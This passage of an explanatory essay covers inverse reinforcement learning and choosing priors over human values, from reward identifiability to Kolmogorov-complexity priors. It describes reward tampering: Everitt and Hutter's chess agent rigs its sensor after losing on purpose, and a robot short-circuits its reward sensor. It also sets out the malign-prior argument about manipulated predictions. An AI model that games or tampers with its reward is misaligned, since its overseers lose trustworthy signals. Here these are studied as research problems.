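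Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to this. In our example, pick any number L, and assign a reward of 9L to getting lighter and −L to staying heavier. The average is 0 when the chance of getting lighter is 0.1, so the old behaviour fits, but it is L when the chance is 0.2. In general, wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose any average reward and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the old data perfectly. However, any sensible prior would give most of these extreme reward functions very little weight, and the theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Rawat and Rust also cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who found important classes of predictions that are the same whichever of the fitting reward functions is true.

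### Correcting for impatience

The discount factor has to stay the same too, which is a problem for anyone who wants to help an impatient person. So far, we have assumed that each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), so the first step of delay reduces the weight most. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it, exercising and enjoying the benefits have rewards of −1, −16 and 30 in successive steps. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so the membership seems worth buying. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

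Such a person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. In Skalse and Abate's terms, a resolute agent buys the membership and exercises as planned, a naïve agent buys it but then doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated agent expects not to exercise, so never buys it. A gym that only knows who bought a membership can't tell the resolute customers from the naïve ones.

But even an observer who knows the discount function and the kind of agent they are watching may be unable to work out what the person would do if they were more patient. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly every environment in which episodes end after a limited number of steps. The result requires only that the agent can make some state more or less likely, and that the agent's weight on the next step differs from the more patient standard.

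In the example of the walk home, hyperbolic discounting makes getting home through the park worth 10/2 = 5, so the person takes the bus, which is worth 8. A shaped reward function that adds 2.5 to the first step and subtracts 5 from the second gives the walk the same value, since 2.5 + 5/2 = 5. If a helper plans for this person with a constant discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 9 under the original rewards and beats the bus. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth only 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, and the bus wins. The person's behaviour fits both reward functions, so the helper can't use it to decide whether to recommend the walk or the bus.

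### Watching the same person somewhere else

An observer can deliberately choose new environments to expose a wrong reward function. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x, and often passes through a square y on the way. The observer can't tell whether the agent likes y as well or y just happens to be on the route. To find out, the observer can move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, it likes y too. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must then be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

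Amin and Singh then ask how many experiments it would take if the observer could set any transition probabilities at all. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in a state and moving to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeat the procedure for the worst state.
2. From every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust each α, halving the range every time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. The rescaled reward of that state is then about 1 − α.

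The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. With a hundred states and an error of 0.01, the observer would need about twenty experiments. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the observer sees its complete policy in each experiment.

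Real observers can't rearrange the world like this, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of environments. The observer always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions, however the agent responds. If the best strategy needs n environments to eliminate a certain volume, this rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) to come within ε of that volume, where V bounds the initial volume. In simulated mazes with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, even the best analysis of a single maze left an error of more than 5.

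Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that a noisy agent's choices in two sufficiently different environments identify its rewards up to a constant. Skalse and Abate noted in 2024 that Cao and colleagues assume the agent maximises causal entropy and its rewards depend only on the state and the action.

The cake-eater shows how this works. An observer who sees the person both before and after the better diet needs a single reward function that fits both records. A shaped reward function has to use the same potentials in both cases, because eating always makes the person heavier and skipping while lighter always keeps them lighter, whichever diet they follow. For skipping while heavier, it then needs

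0.1 Φ(lighter) + 0.9 Φ(heavier) = 0.2 Φ(lighter) + 0.8 Φ(heavier)

which is only true if the two potentials are equal. Equal potentials just add a constant to every reward, so the ambiguity is gone.

A diet that raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.101 would do just as well with unlimited data, but it would be nearly useless with real data. The difference between the candidates' predictions would be about a hundred times smaller, so the observer would need something like 10,000 times as many evenings to detect it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour that makes this precise by bounding the error in terms of how different the environments are.

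### Choosing which environments to watch

Because demonstrations are hard to obtain, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose which environment the next one comes from. For each environment in a fixed set, the observer calculates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the rewards changed slightly in a given direction. If the behaviour wouldn't change at all, as with potential shaping, demonstrations from that environment reveal nothing about that change in the rewards. The observer takes the environments in turn until the estimate of the rewards is good enough to guide the choice, then always picks the one expected to give the most information about whatever is still uncertain.

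With n rounds of m demonstrations each, the reward lost by relying on the estimate, in the worst environment of the set, is at most of the order of

d* × d / (n × m)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions in which the set can reveal the rewards at all, and d* is a similar number that also takes account of how variable the expert's behaviour is. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the starting phase, whereas for simply taking turns throughout, Villin and colleagues can only guarantee a bound that grows with it.

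The guarantee requires that the rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the expert maximises causal entropy with a known constant, the starting phase takes up no more than half the rounds, and m is not too large. Environments outside the set have a further error that more data from the set cannot reduce. This error depends on how much the new environment relies on directions that the set never reveals.

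In tests with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the first round got as far with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The method often picked mazes with no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same to them. Choosing actively brought no benefit when all the environments revealed the same things. The starting phase seems longer than necessary, since leaving it out gave better results when the environments were very diverse. The experts were all simulated and followed the same choice model that the method assumes, so these tests don't show how well it would work with people.

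Asking people to compare stretches of behaviour also reduces the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons determine all the rewards except those for impossible steps. A comparison can be as short as one step against no step, so the walker could say whether they would like to go to the park if nothing followed from it. This too depends on knowing exactly how noisy the answers are. Answers without noise would show which stretches the person prefers, but not by how much.

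### Odd goals and false beliefs

So far we have assumed that the person knows how the world works. Suppose a patient cake-eater (with γ = 0.99) values each lighter evening at 2, but believes that skipping the cake has only a 0.005 chance of making them lighter, when the true chance is 0.1. On that belief, skipping is worth 66 and eating is worth 100, so they eat. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds will conclude that they value a lighter evening at less than 1.1. The observer has mistaken a false belief for a weak preference, and will offer the person cake when correct information would help them more.

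Rawat and Rust explain why choices alone can't settle this. Under the logit formula, an observer can learn only the differences between the values of actions from choice probabilities, and each value combines the reward with what the person expects to happen next. In the cake example, the policy consists of two numbers, the chance of eating when heavier and when lighter, but the observer wants to recover four rewards, four beliefs about where actions lead, and a discount factor.

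Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from data and treat them as known. Potential shaping remains, so analysts often add an anchor, an action whose reward they claim to know in every state. Rawat and Rust mention a study of serial fiction that sets the reward for no longer reading to zero. If the discount factor is also known, there are exactly as many unknown rewards as observed probabilities, and the rewards have a unique solution.

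This works only if the anchor is right. When the cake-eater is lighter, skipping comes with the reward of 2 they get for a lighter evening, but an analyst might naturally set the reward for skipping to zero in both states. If the patient cake-eater knows the true odds and is Boltzmann-rational, the analyst will then infer rewards for eating of about −0.8 when heavier and −17 when lighter, and conclude that someone who likes cake hates it. The model would still fit their behaviour perfectly.

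If the rewards are known, we can instead infer beliefs from choices. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 for professional tennis players, reasonably assuming that a server cares only about winning the game. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they inferred what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions, and argued that distorted beliefs explained the servers' mistakes. Few situations outside sport have such an obvious goal. For the cake-eater, it may be simpler to tell them the real odds and see whether they stop, although carrying on could just mean that they didn't believe those odds.

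## Choosing a simplicity prior over utility functions

When no further observation can separate two reward functions, the observer has to rely on a prior to choose between them. In the salad example, the prior was flat, giving each candidate a probability of one third. An observer who prefers simple explanations might instead lean towards indifference, which has a shorter description because it doesn't specify which dish the person likes. Suppose indifference gets four times the prior weight of either preference, and β is still 1.

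| Record | Salad better (+1) | Indifferent (0) | Burger better (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dinners yet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 salads in 10 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 28 salads in 40 | 0.86 | 0.14 | less than 0.000001 |

After ten dinners, indifference is still more probable than a preference for salad, whereas under the flat prior the preference for salad had already reached a probability of 0.68. At the same rate, the two become equally probable after around 17 dinners, and after forty the preference for salad is about six times as probable as indifference. So if the observer was wrong to favour indifference, the mistake delayed them by a couple of weeks.

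For the person who walks home through the park, the plain and shaped reward functions predict the same walks. As with the cake on the kitchen counter, the record therefore can't shift the odds between them. An observer who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the plain function will still be at 4 to 1 after ten thousand walks, so recording more walks can't correct the prior if it is wrong.

A simplicity prior can also lead to wrong inferences when the choice model is too permissive. An observer who assumes that people choose optimally, and always picks the simplest reward function that fits their choices, will infer a reward of zero everywhere and conclude that people have no preferences.

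### Counting bits

The factor of four was a guess, and Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to replace such guesses with a measurement. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

For a utility function, x can be the table of numbers it assigns to outcomes. If a person either likes (1) or doesn't like (0) each of the 1,000 dishes on a menu, the full table takes 1,000 bits. If the person likes exactly the dishes without meat, a short program that checks the ingredients can produce the same table. Most tables have no such short program. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of 989 bits or less, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. *Deep neural networks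 have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the complexity of most strings is extremely close to their length. An observer who uses a simplicity prior expects people's tastes to be among the few that have a pattern.

Solomonoff's universal prior turns program lengths into probabilities. Imagine choosing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting any particular program of length ℓ is 2 to the power of −ℓ, and adding up these chances over all programs p that output x gives

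m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) ≈ 2^(−K(x))

where the approximation holds up to a constant factor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this builds in two assumptions: that an outcome deserves more probability if shorter programs produce it, and that it deserves more if a larger number of programs produce it.

Each extra bit halves the weight, so the four-to-one prior in the salad example is a difference of two bits. When the person orders salad 70% of the time, each dinner provides on average about 0.12 bits of evidence for the preference over indifference, so overcoming the two-bit difference took 17 dinners. Overcoming a 100-bit difference would take about 870.

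The universal prior is attractive because it rules out nothing a computer could calculate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that it combines Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that is consistent with the evidence. Also, if a program generates a sequence of observations, the number of wrong predictions an observer makes using this prior is bounded in terms of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

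### The choice of language

K(x) depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, the dependence is limited. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for V in U. Putting that interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U, so the description of x grows by at most the interpreter's length, whatever x is. The corresponding universal priors stay within constant factors of each other. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of language as largely insignificant.

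The choice of language is harder to dismiss when inferring values. If the interpreter between two languages is 1,000 bits long, their priors can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than a record of anyone's dinner choices could make up for. One can also always design a universal language that gives a chosen utility function a one-bit program.

Neth connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. After a long row of zeros, most people expect another zero, and in an ordinary programming language "all zeros" does have a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". In a language with stranger basic operations, the second program can be shorter. Similarly, if someone has chosen salad at every dinner so far, "prefers salad" and "prefers salad until 2030 and burgers afterwards" both fit those choices. The second sounds more complicated only because English has no single word for it.

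Defenders of the universal prior reply that the disagreement is temporary, because observers who start from different universal priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. This reply works for the diner, whose orders in 2030 will settle the question, but not for the walker, because observers who disagree about the walker's rewards already make the same predictions. If one language makes the plain reward shorter and another makes the shaped reward shorter, two observers using these languages can predict every walk equally well and never agree on what the person values, however long they watch.

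A similar problem arises when an agent acts on the prior instead of only predicting with it. AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter designed around the universal prior. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that changing the language changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, but that no such bound can hold for AIXI's behaviour. One bad choice of language in the thesis produces a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent expects disaster if it departs from a given policy. As long as that policy keeps yielding some reward, the agent never tries anything else and never learns that it was wrong. One could require the language to have a short interpreter in some reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language.

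Also, no program computes K(x) for every x. To be sure that a program is the shortest, the observer would have to know what all the shorter ones output. Some of them run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Computable approximations to the universal prior exist, but Neth argues that different approximations don't always converge, so proponents who use them can't rely on the reply about convergence.

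If there are only a few candidate utility functions, an observer can write each one as compactly as they can and count the bits. The count is an upper bound on K, since a shorter program may exist. This seems acceptable in practice, as long as the observer treats the resulting prior as a judgement about which descriptions are natural.

### Agents that learn what to value

In most of the work so far, a person or a program first infers someone's rewards and then uses the result. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) makes the inference part of how an agent chooses its actions. This agent, called a value learner, starts out not knowing its own utility function. It assigns probabilities to many candidates, updates them on what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates. The designer has to supply the probability of each utility function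 given each possible observation.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, build a concrete version. The agent has a prior C(u) over utility functions, and a human sends it a reward r that reports how good the current state s is. The posterior is

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

where the bracket is 1 if u gives state s exactly the value r, and 0 otherwise. To learn from a person's actions, the designer can replace the bracket with the probability that someone with utility function u would take the observed action, which brings back the Bayesian calculation for the dinners.

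Their main worry is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. In one example, a chess-playing agent can either lose a game or stay in a neutral position. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which is the true one, and +1 under the second. The prior assigns probability 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second. An unconstrained agent will lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second utility function fits that report, so the agent becomes certain that losing was good.

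Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to actions after which the rewards it expects to see match those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. They prove that such an agent values an action by its expected utility under the prior. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays in the neutral position. If the two prior probabilities were swapped, losing would be worth +1/3 and the safeguard would let the agent lose on purpose, so the agent's first move still depends on the designer's prior.

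To build a prior for a toy experiment with ten utility functions, Everitt and Hutter sorted the functions by whether certain terms in their formulas were zero and gave each a weight of 1 divided by its place in the list, so the first got ten times the weight of the last. They left open whether anyone could construct a universal prior over utility functions that also matches the agent's predictions about rewards. Universal priors also include programs that stop producing output partway and so describe only the beginning of a history. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and have to decide how to value these incomplete histories. One existing interpretation is that the missing part represents a chance that the agent dies.

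### Criteria that a computer can apply

Most practical methods replace program length with something easier to count. Besides simplicity, a prior can favour goals that the person pursues competently, and an observer of many people can prefer explanations with fewer types of person.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers someone whose rewards may change over time. Its first criterion is that the inferred rewards should change as rarely as possible. Suppose a diner orders salad 73% of the time for twenty days and burgers 73% of the time for the next ten. Rewards of 1 for salad and 0 for a burger fit the first day, but so do 5 and 4, so an observer could assign different rewards every day and still fit the diner's choices. The explanation with the fewest changes has only one, on day 21.

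Shehab and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes, without searching through the enormous number of combinations. The algorithm starts from the last day and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as one fixed reward function can explain it, then starts a new period. If several reward functions can explain a period, it takes any of them. Real choice frequencies vary from day to day, and an exact fit would treat each variation as a change of taste, so there is also a version that allows for estimation error.

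The second criterion is to explain all the rewards with as few features as possible. A year of daily rewards for a thousand dishes might depend on only two features, such as price and healthiness, whose weights vary from day to day. The matrix of rewards would then have rank 2. Minimising rank is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues suggest solving an easier convex problem that approximates it.

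Both criteria are much narrower than Kolmogorov complexity. A reward function that never changes counts as simple by the first criterion even if it is a random table of a thousand numbers. Whether this narrowness matters depends on the person, since assuming few switches seems sensible for a commuter over a month but less so for a child over ten years.

An observer could also average all the reward functions that fit, rather than pick one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, do this for an observer who has to predict good behaviour in a new environment. They call methods that plan with any one fitting reward function "best-case", because these do well if that function is the true one. "Worst-case" methods guard against the most damaging candidate, which can make them too cautious. Averaging lies between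 the two. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best under the average reward function also does best on average over the candidates.

The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, though, so it has no average until the observer bounds it, and the choice of bounds affects the answer. In the example of the walk home, each value of the park's potential gives another reward function that fits. If the observer allows potentials from −5 to 5, the average potential is 0, which gives back the plain reward of 10 for getting home. If they allow 0 to 10, the average is 5, which gives the shaped reward of 4.5 and 5. A friend offering a lift would drop the walker at the park in the first case and at the office in the second.

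A common choice is to let every reward range uniformly from −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior, though uniform over rewards, makes some behaviours more likely than others. Suppose a diner can eat at home or go out, and must choose between two restaurants after going out. If the observer draws the rewards of the three meals independently from that range, each meal is the best one a third of the time, so the prior gives a probability of two thirds to going out before anyone has seen the diner do anything. Lazzati and Metelli reshape the bounded set of rewards so that every policy is equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for its centre.

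Being neutral between policies is a clear principle, but it is close to the opposite of a simplicity prior. It gives "always eats at home" no more weight than a policy with no pattern. That may suit an observer who knows nothing about the person, but one who knows that people's tastes usually have patterns would be ignoring that information by using a neutral prior.

### Are human values simple?

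A simplicity prior works best if the truth is simple, and many writers on AI doubt that human values are. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) calls them "incredibly complex" and proposes estimating them from behaviour for that reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that what people care about doesn't reduce to happiness or any other short formula, a claim he calls the complexity of value. He adds that leaving out one component could ruin the result. For example, a future optimised for everything people value except variety might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

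The genome seems to limit this complexity, at least for innate values. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. But people also acquire values from their families and experiences, and the genome doesn't limit those. The count also leaves out the chemistry that turns the genome into a person, which corresponds to the programming language. And the limit is very loose. If a person's values took one megabyte more to describe than some simpler rival, then at 0.12 bits per dinner the observer would need about 70 million dinners to make up the difference.

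That figure is too pessimistic, since most choices provide more information than a choice between salad and a burger, and an observer can learn about one value at a time. But it does show where a simplicity prior goes wrong. Each additional value adds bits to the description, and the observer will include it only once the choices provide enough evidence to outweigh the added length. Values that people seldom get to act on will tend to be left out, which is exactly the kind of omission that worries Yudkowsky. But a preference for short descriptions can also lead the observer to infer values that no choice has revealed. "Wants to stay healthy" is shorter than a list of every danger the person has avoided, and it also covers the scorpion in the bedroom. So a simplicity prior can still be useful when values are complex, provided that much of the complexity follows from more general concerns.

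Wei Dai warned in 2010 against assuming that complex values must lead to complex outcomes. He imagined an alien with all the values of an ordinary human and one more, a wish to fill the universe with a substance that does nothing except feel pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than about everything else but has no way to achieve it, so it lives much like anybody else. If it had a powerful enough machine, it would fill the universe with the substance, and the future would be very simple even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than a human's.

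The alien's choices look like a human's, so an observer using a simplicity prior would leave out the extra wish and miss what matters most to the alien. Dai argued that humans may also have dominant values that haven't shown in their choices because their options are limited. A more complex prior wouldn't solve this, because there are endless possible extra wishes and the choices don't support any of them over the others.

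### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The universal prior may have a stranger fault. Its programs include some that simulate entire universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that such beings could influence anyone who relied on the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out a version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

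1. An observer uses the universal prior to predict something important, such as what a person would want after long reflection.
2. The straightforward program simulates our universe and picks out that person's behaviour within it.
3. Another program simulates a different universe with simpler laws, where beings with a lot of computing power run their own simulation of ours and publish the person's behaviour somewhere easy to find.
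4. If the second program is shorter, it gets more weight. With lengths of 995 and 1,000 bits, it gets 32 times as much.
5. The beings have matched every observation so far, so no evidence counts against their program. At a moment that matters to them, they change the output to suit their own values.

This case is like the earlier example of the diner who switches to burgers in 2030, except that here the beings choose when the switch happens. The bound on prediction errors still limits how often they can succeed, because each false prediction counts against the programs that made it. Someone who uses the predictions for thousands of small decisions would therefore lose little, but someone who uses a single prediction to set the goals of a powerful machine might never benefit from the correction.

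The argument requires universes simpler than ours to produce beings who care about what happens elsewhere. Those beings must work out who uses the universal prior, in which language, and for which decisions. Pointing to their published output must also take fewer bits than pointing directly to the person. Christiano thinks it might, because the beings can aim at the few places where predictions have large consequences, whereas the straightforward program needs bits to specify which of countless places the data come from. Nobody can compute these program lengths, so it is hard to say how likely step 4 is.

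Critics also doubt that the beings would have anyone to influence. The universal prior is uncomputable and contains only computable universes, so nobody inside one could run it exactly. Real users would have approximations with limited computing time. A prior that also penalises slow programs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, would count heavily against simulating one universe inside another. That penalty isn't a decisive answer, because it also counts against the straightforward program, and a program containing beings who found a faster way to predict the person might still get more weight.

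None of the priors that researchers have used to infer rewards is open to this attack, because ten formulas, or the weights on a handful of features, can't encode a simulated civilisation. The risk arises only when the observer searches a space of programs rich enough to contain other agents, and that richness is also what made the universal prior attractive.

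## Why simplicity fails when the person's errors are unknown

In most of the examples so far, the observer knew how the person turns values into behaviour and only had to find the values. An observer of a real person has to infer both from the same behaviour. When the cake-eater takes another slice, that could reflect a preference or a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in 2018 that a simplicity prior can't settle which it is by picking the shortest combination of values and mistakes that explains the behaviour.

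In their terms, the planner p turns the person's reward function R into a policy, with every bias, limit and false belief included. A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) such that

p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real observer knows. An observer who can already predict every action has nothing left to learn from watching, so any remaining uncertainty is not due to a lack of data.

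### Any values fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The paper calls this proof trivial, but it means that the cake-eater's behaviour is compatible with loving cake, hating cake, or caring only about stamp collecting, if we can choose a planner to match each preference.

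Watching the person in new environments doesn't help here, although it did in Amin and Singh's maze. There, the observer knew that the agent acted optimally, so an agent that walked to a square and stayed must have liked that square. Without that knowledge, the agent might instead hate the square and be very bad at avoiding it. Asking the person doesn't help either, because answering is one more action for the planner to explain.

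In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given the values, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This quantity is undefined without a prior over planners, P(p). An observer who assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational puts all the prior probability on one planner.

### Half of the worst possible loss

A theorem about robots with unreliable sensors shows how much harm a helper could do in this position. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. If the sensor could be wrong in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly treat human behaviour as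 a corrupted signal of what a perfectly rational person would do.

The regret Reg(π, R) is the value a helper loses by following π instead of the best policy for R. If every reward function is still possible, then for any policy π the helper might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the left side takes the worst reward function for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of any policy π′ and any reward function.

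The proof assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each reward function R with 1 − R. Suppose that over t steps the best policy for R gets a total reward of M, the worst gets m, and the helper gets G. The helper's regret is then M − G. Under 1 − R, the best possible total is t − m and the helper gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

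Suppose a helper can serve or hide the cake on each of ten evenings, and the person gets a reward of 1 on each evening that goes as they want and 0 otherwise. Always serving it or always hiding it loses 10 if the person wanted the opposite. Alternating loses 5 in either case, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper objected that this theorem was not new and urged them to emphasize their claims about simplicity instead. That seems right. The bound concerns the worst case and treats a wish for cake and a wish for endless toothache as equally plausible. Similar "no free lunch" theorems exist in other parts of machine learning, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around them.

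### Three degenerate explanations

Suppose the cake-eater's full policy is to eat the cake every evening, whether heavier or lighter. A sensible decomposition might be that they value a slice at 1 and a lighter evening at 2, and plan patiently, but give in when the cake is on the counter, as it always is. Here are three decompositions that fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward function | The person, on this account | What a helper would do |
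|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats every evening, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | wants nothing | anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for eating, 0 for skipping | wants to do exactly what they do | serve the cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for eating, 0 for skipping | hates every slice and always picks what they like least | hide the cake |

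Mindermann and Armstrong call these planner-reward pairs degenerate, and we can build them for any policy π. The greedy pair uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 whenever the person does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function.

In the first two pairs the person never makes a mistake. The greedy pair treats every lapse as a goal, so a helper who maximises R_π just copies the person. Copying is harmless if the aim is only to imitate, which one reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong took to be the usual purpose of IRL. The anti-greedy pair is worse, because a helper who believed it would work against the person in everything.

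### Converting any explanation into a degenerate one

These pairs look contrived, and we might expect a simplicity prior to give them little weight. But they are short, because we can make each of them from any other decomposition (p, R) in a few steps:

1. Apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that always returns π, and attach a reward of zero.
3. For the greedy pair, write the reward function R_π and attach the greedy planner.
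4. For the anti-greedy pair, take the greedy pair and negate both parts.

In an ordinary programming language, each step in these conversions takes very little code. For example, the greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program for a pair (its Kolmogorov complexity, K), and neither does negating both parts of any pair.

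The second theorem follows at once. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, and convert it. If we write p_π for the indifferent planner,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two. No pair that fits is shorter than (p, R), so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest possible explanation.

Mindermann and Armstrong admit that this depends on the language. A small c excludes languages rigged to make the sensible explanation a single symbol and every other explanation enormously long, because converting the one-symbol pair would add far more than c bits. But there is no agreed test for which languages are reasonable, and they ask only that c be intuitively low. A reviewer of the submitted version objected that the result might mean very little without an upper limit on its constant, since the number of programs within reach grows exponentially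 with that constant. The published paper doesn't give a figure for c either.

The complaint matters because the theorem holds whether a simplicity prior favours the sensible explanation or the degenerate pairs. Suppose (with invented figures) that the shortest explanation of someone's behaviour takes 10,000 bits and c is 20, so the degenerate pairs take at most 10,020 bits. If the sensible explanation is the shortest, the prior could favour it over each degenerate pair by up to about a million to one. If the sensible explanation takes 10,500 bits, the prior favours each degenerate pair over it by at least 2⁴⁸⁰ to 1.

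Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. A prior that also penalises slow programs may not rule out the greedy pair. That pair seems slow because it has to run the whole policy again for every action it considers, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise code of this form and run the policy just once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes the three pairs above but not, say, a pair that treats the person as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. The result is less secure for the cruder penalties that machine learning mostly uses instead of program length. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's forum version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof doesn't clearly carry over to such penalties, though he finds it suggestive.

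### Flipping both signs

We can negate the sensible explanation too. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The negated cake-eater dislikes both slices of cake and being lighter. They work patiently towards whatever they dislike most, and they have the same weakness for cake on the counter.

This explanation sounds absurd, but it is about as short as the original. We only have to make the planner search for the plan with the lowest value instead of the highest, and add a minus sign to the reward function. Negation doesn't always add length, because negating a pair twice returns the original. If negating one pair makes it longer, negating the result must make it shorter. In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of the two pairs therefore differ by at most c bits.

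Suppose the sensible pair is 3 bits shorter. The prior odds in its favour are then 2³, or 8 to 1. Both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, in every environment and under any questioning, so the odds will always be 8 to 1. A helper who weighs the two by their probabilities would act on the average reward function

(8/9) × R + (1/9) × (−R) = (7/9) × R

which ranks everything just as R does, so the helper does the right thing. But if the negated pair is the shorter one by 3 bits, the average is −(7/9) × R, and the helper does the worst thing it can. Even a single bit would decide between these outcomes, and which way it falls depends on details of the programming language.

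This is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on how complicated sensible values are. It is also the easiest part to answer with a small extra assumption. Assuming that people tend to get what they want rather than what they don't want excludes the negated pair, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has replied with a prior that favours goals the person pursues well.

A reader of Armstrong's forum post made a similar point. They had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich that morning, though they could have stabbed themselves with it, and this seemed enough to reject the idea that they always choose what they like least. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy. Excluding people who are always rational or always anti-rational removes the standard degenerate pairs, but he thought many other wrong explanations are also simpler than the right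 one. In his view, an observer who adds enough constraints to exclude them all has practically written out the right one by hand. The reader answered that it might be enough to make the harmful candidates rare. They did not settle this, and the answer depends partly on how much longer the right explanation is than its rivals.

### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

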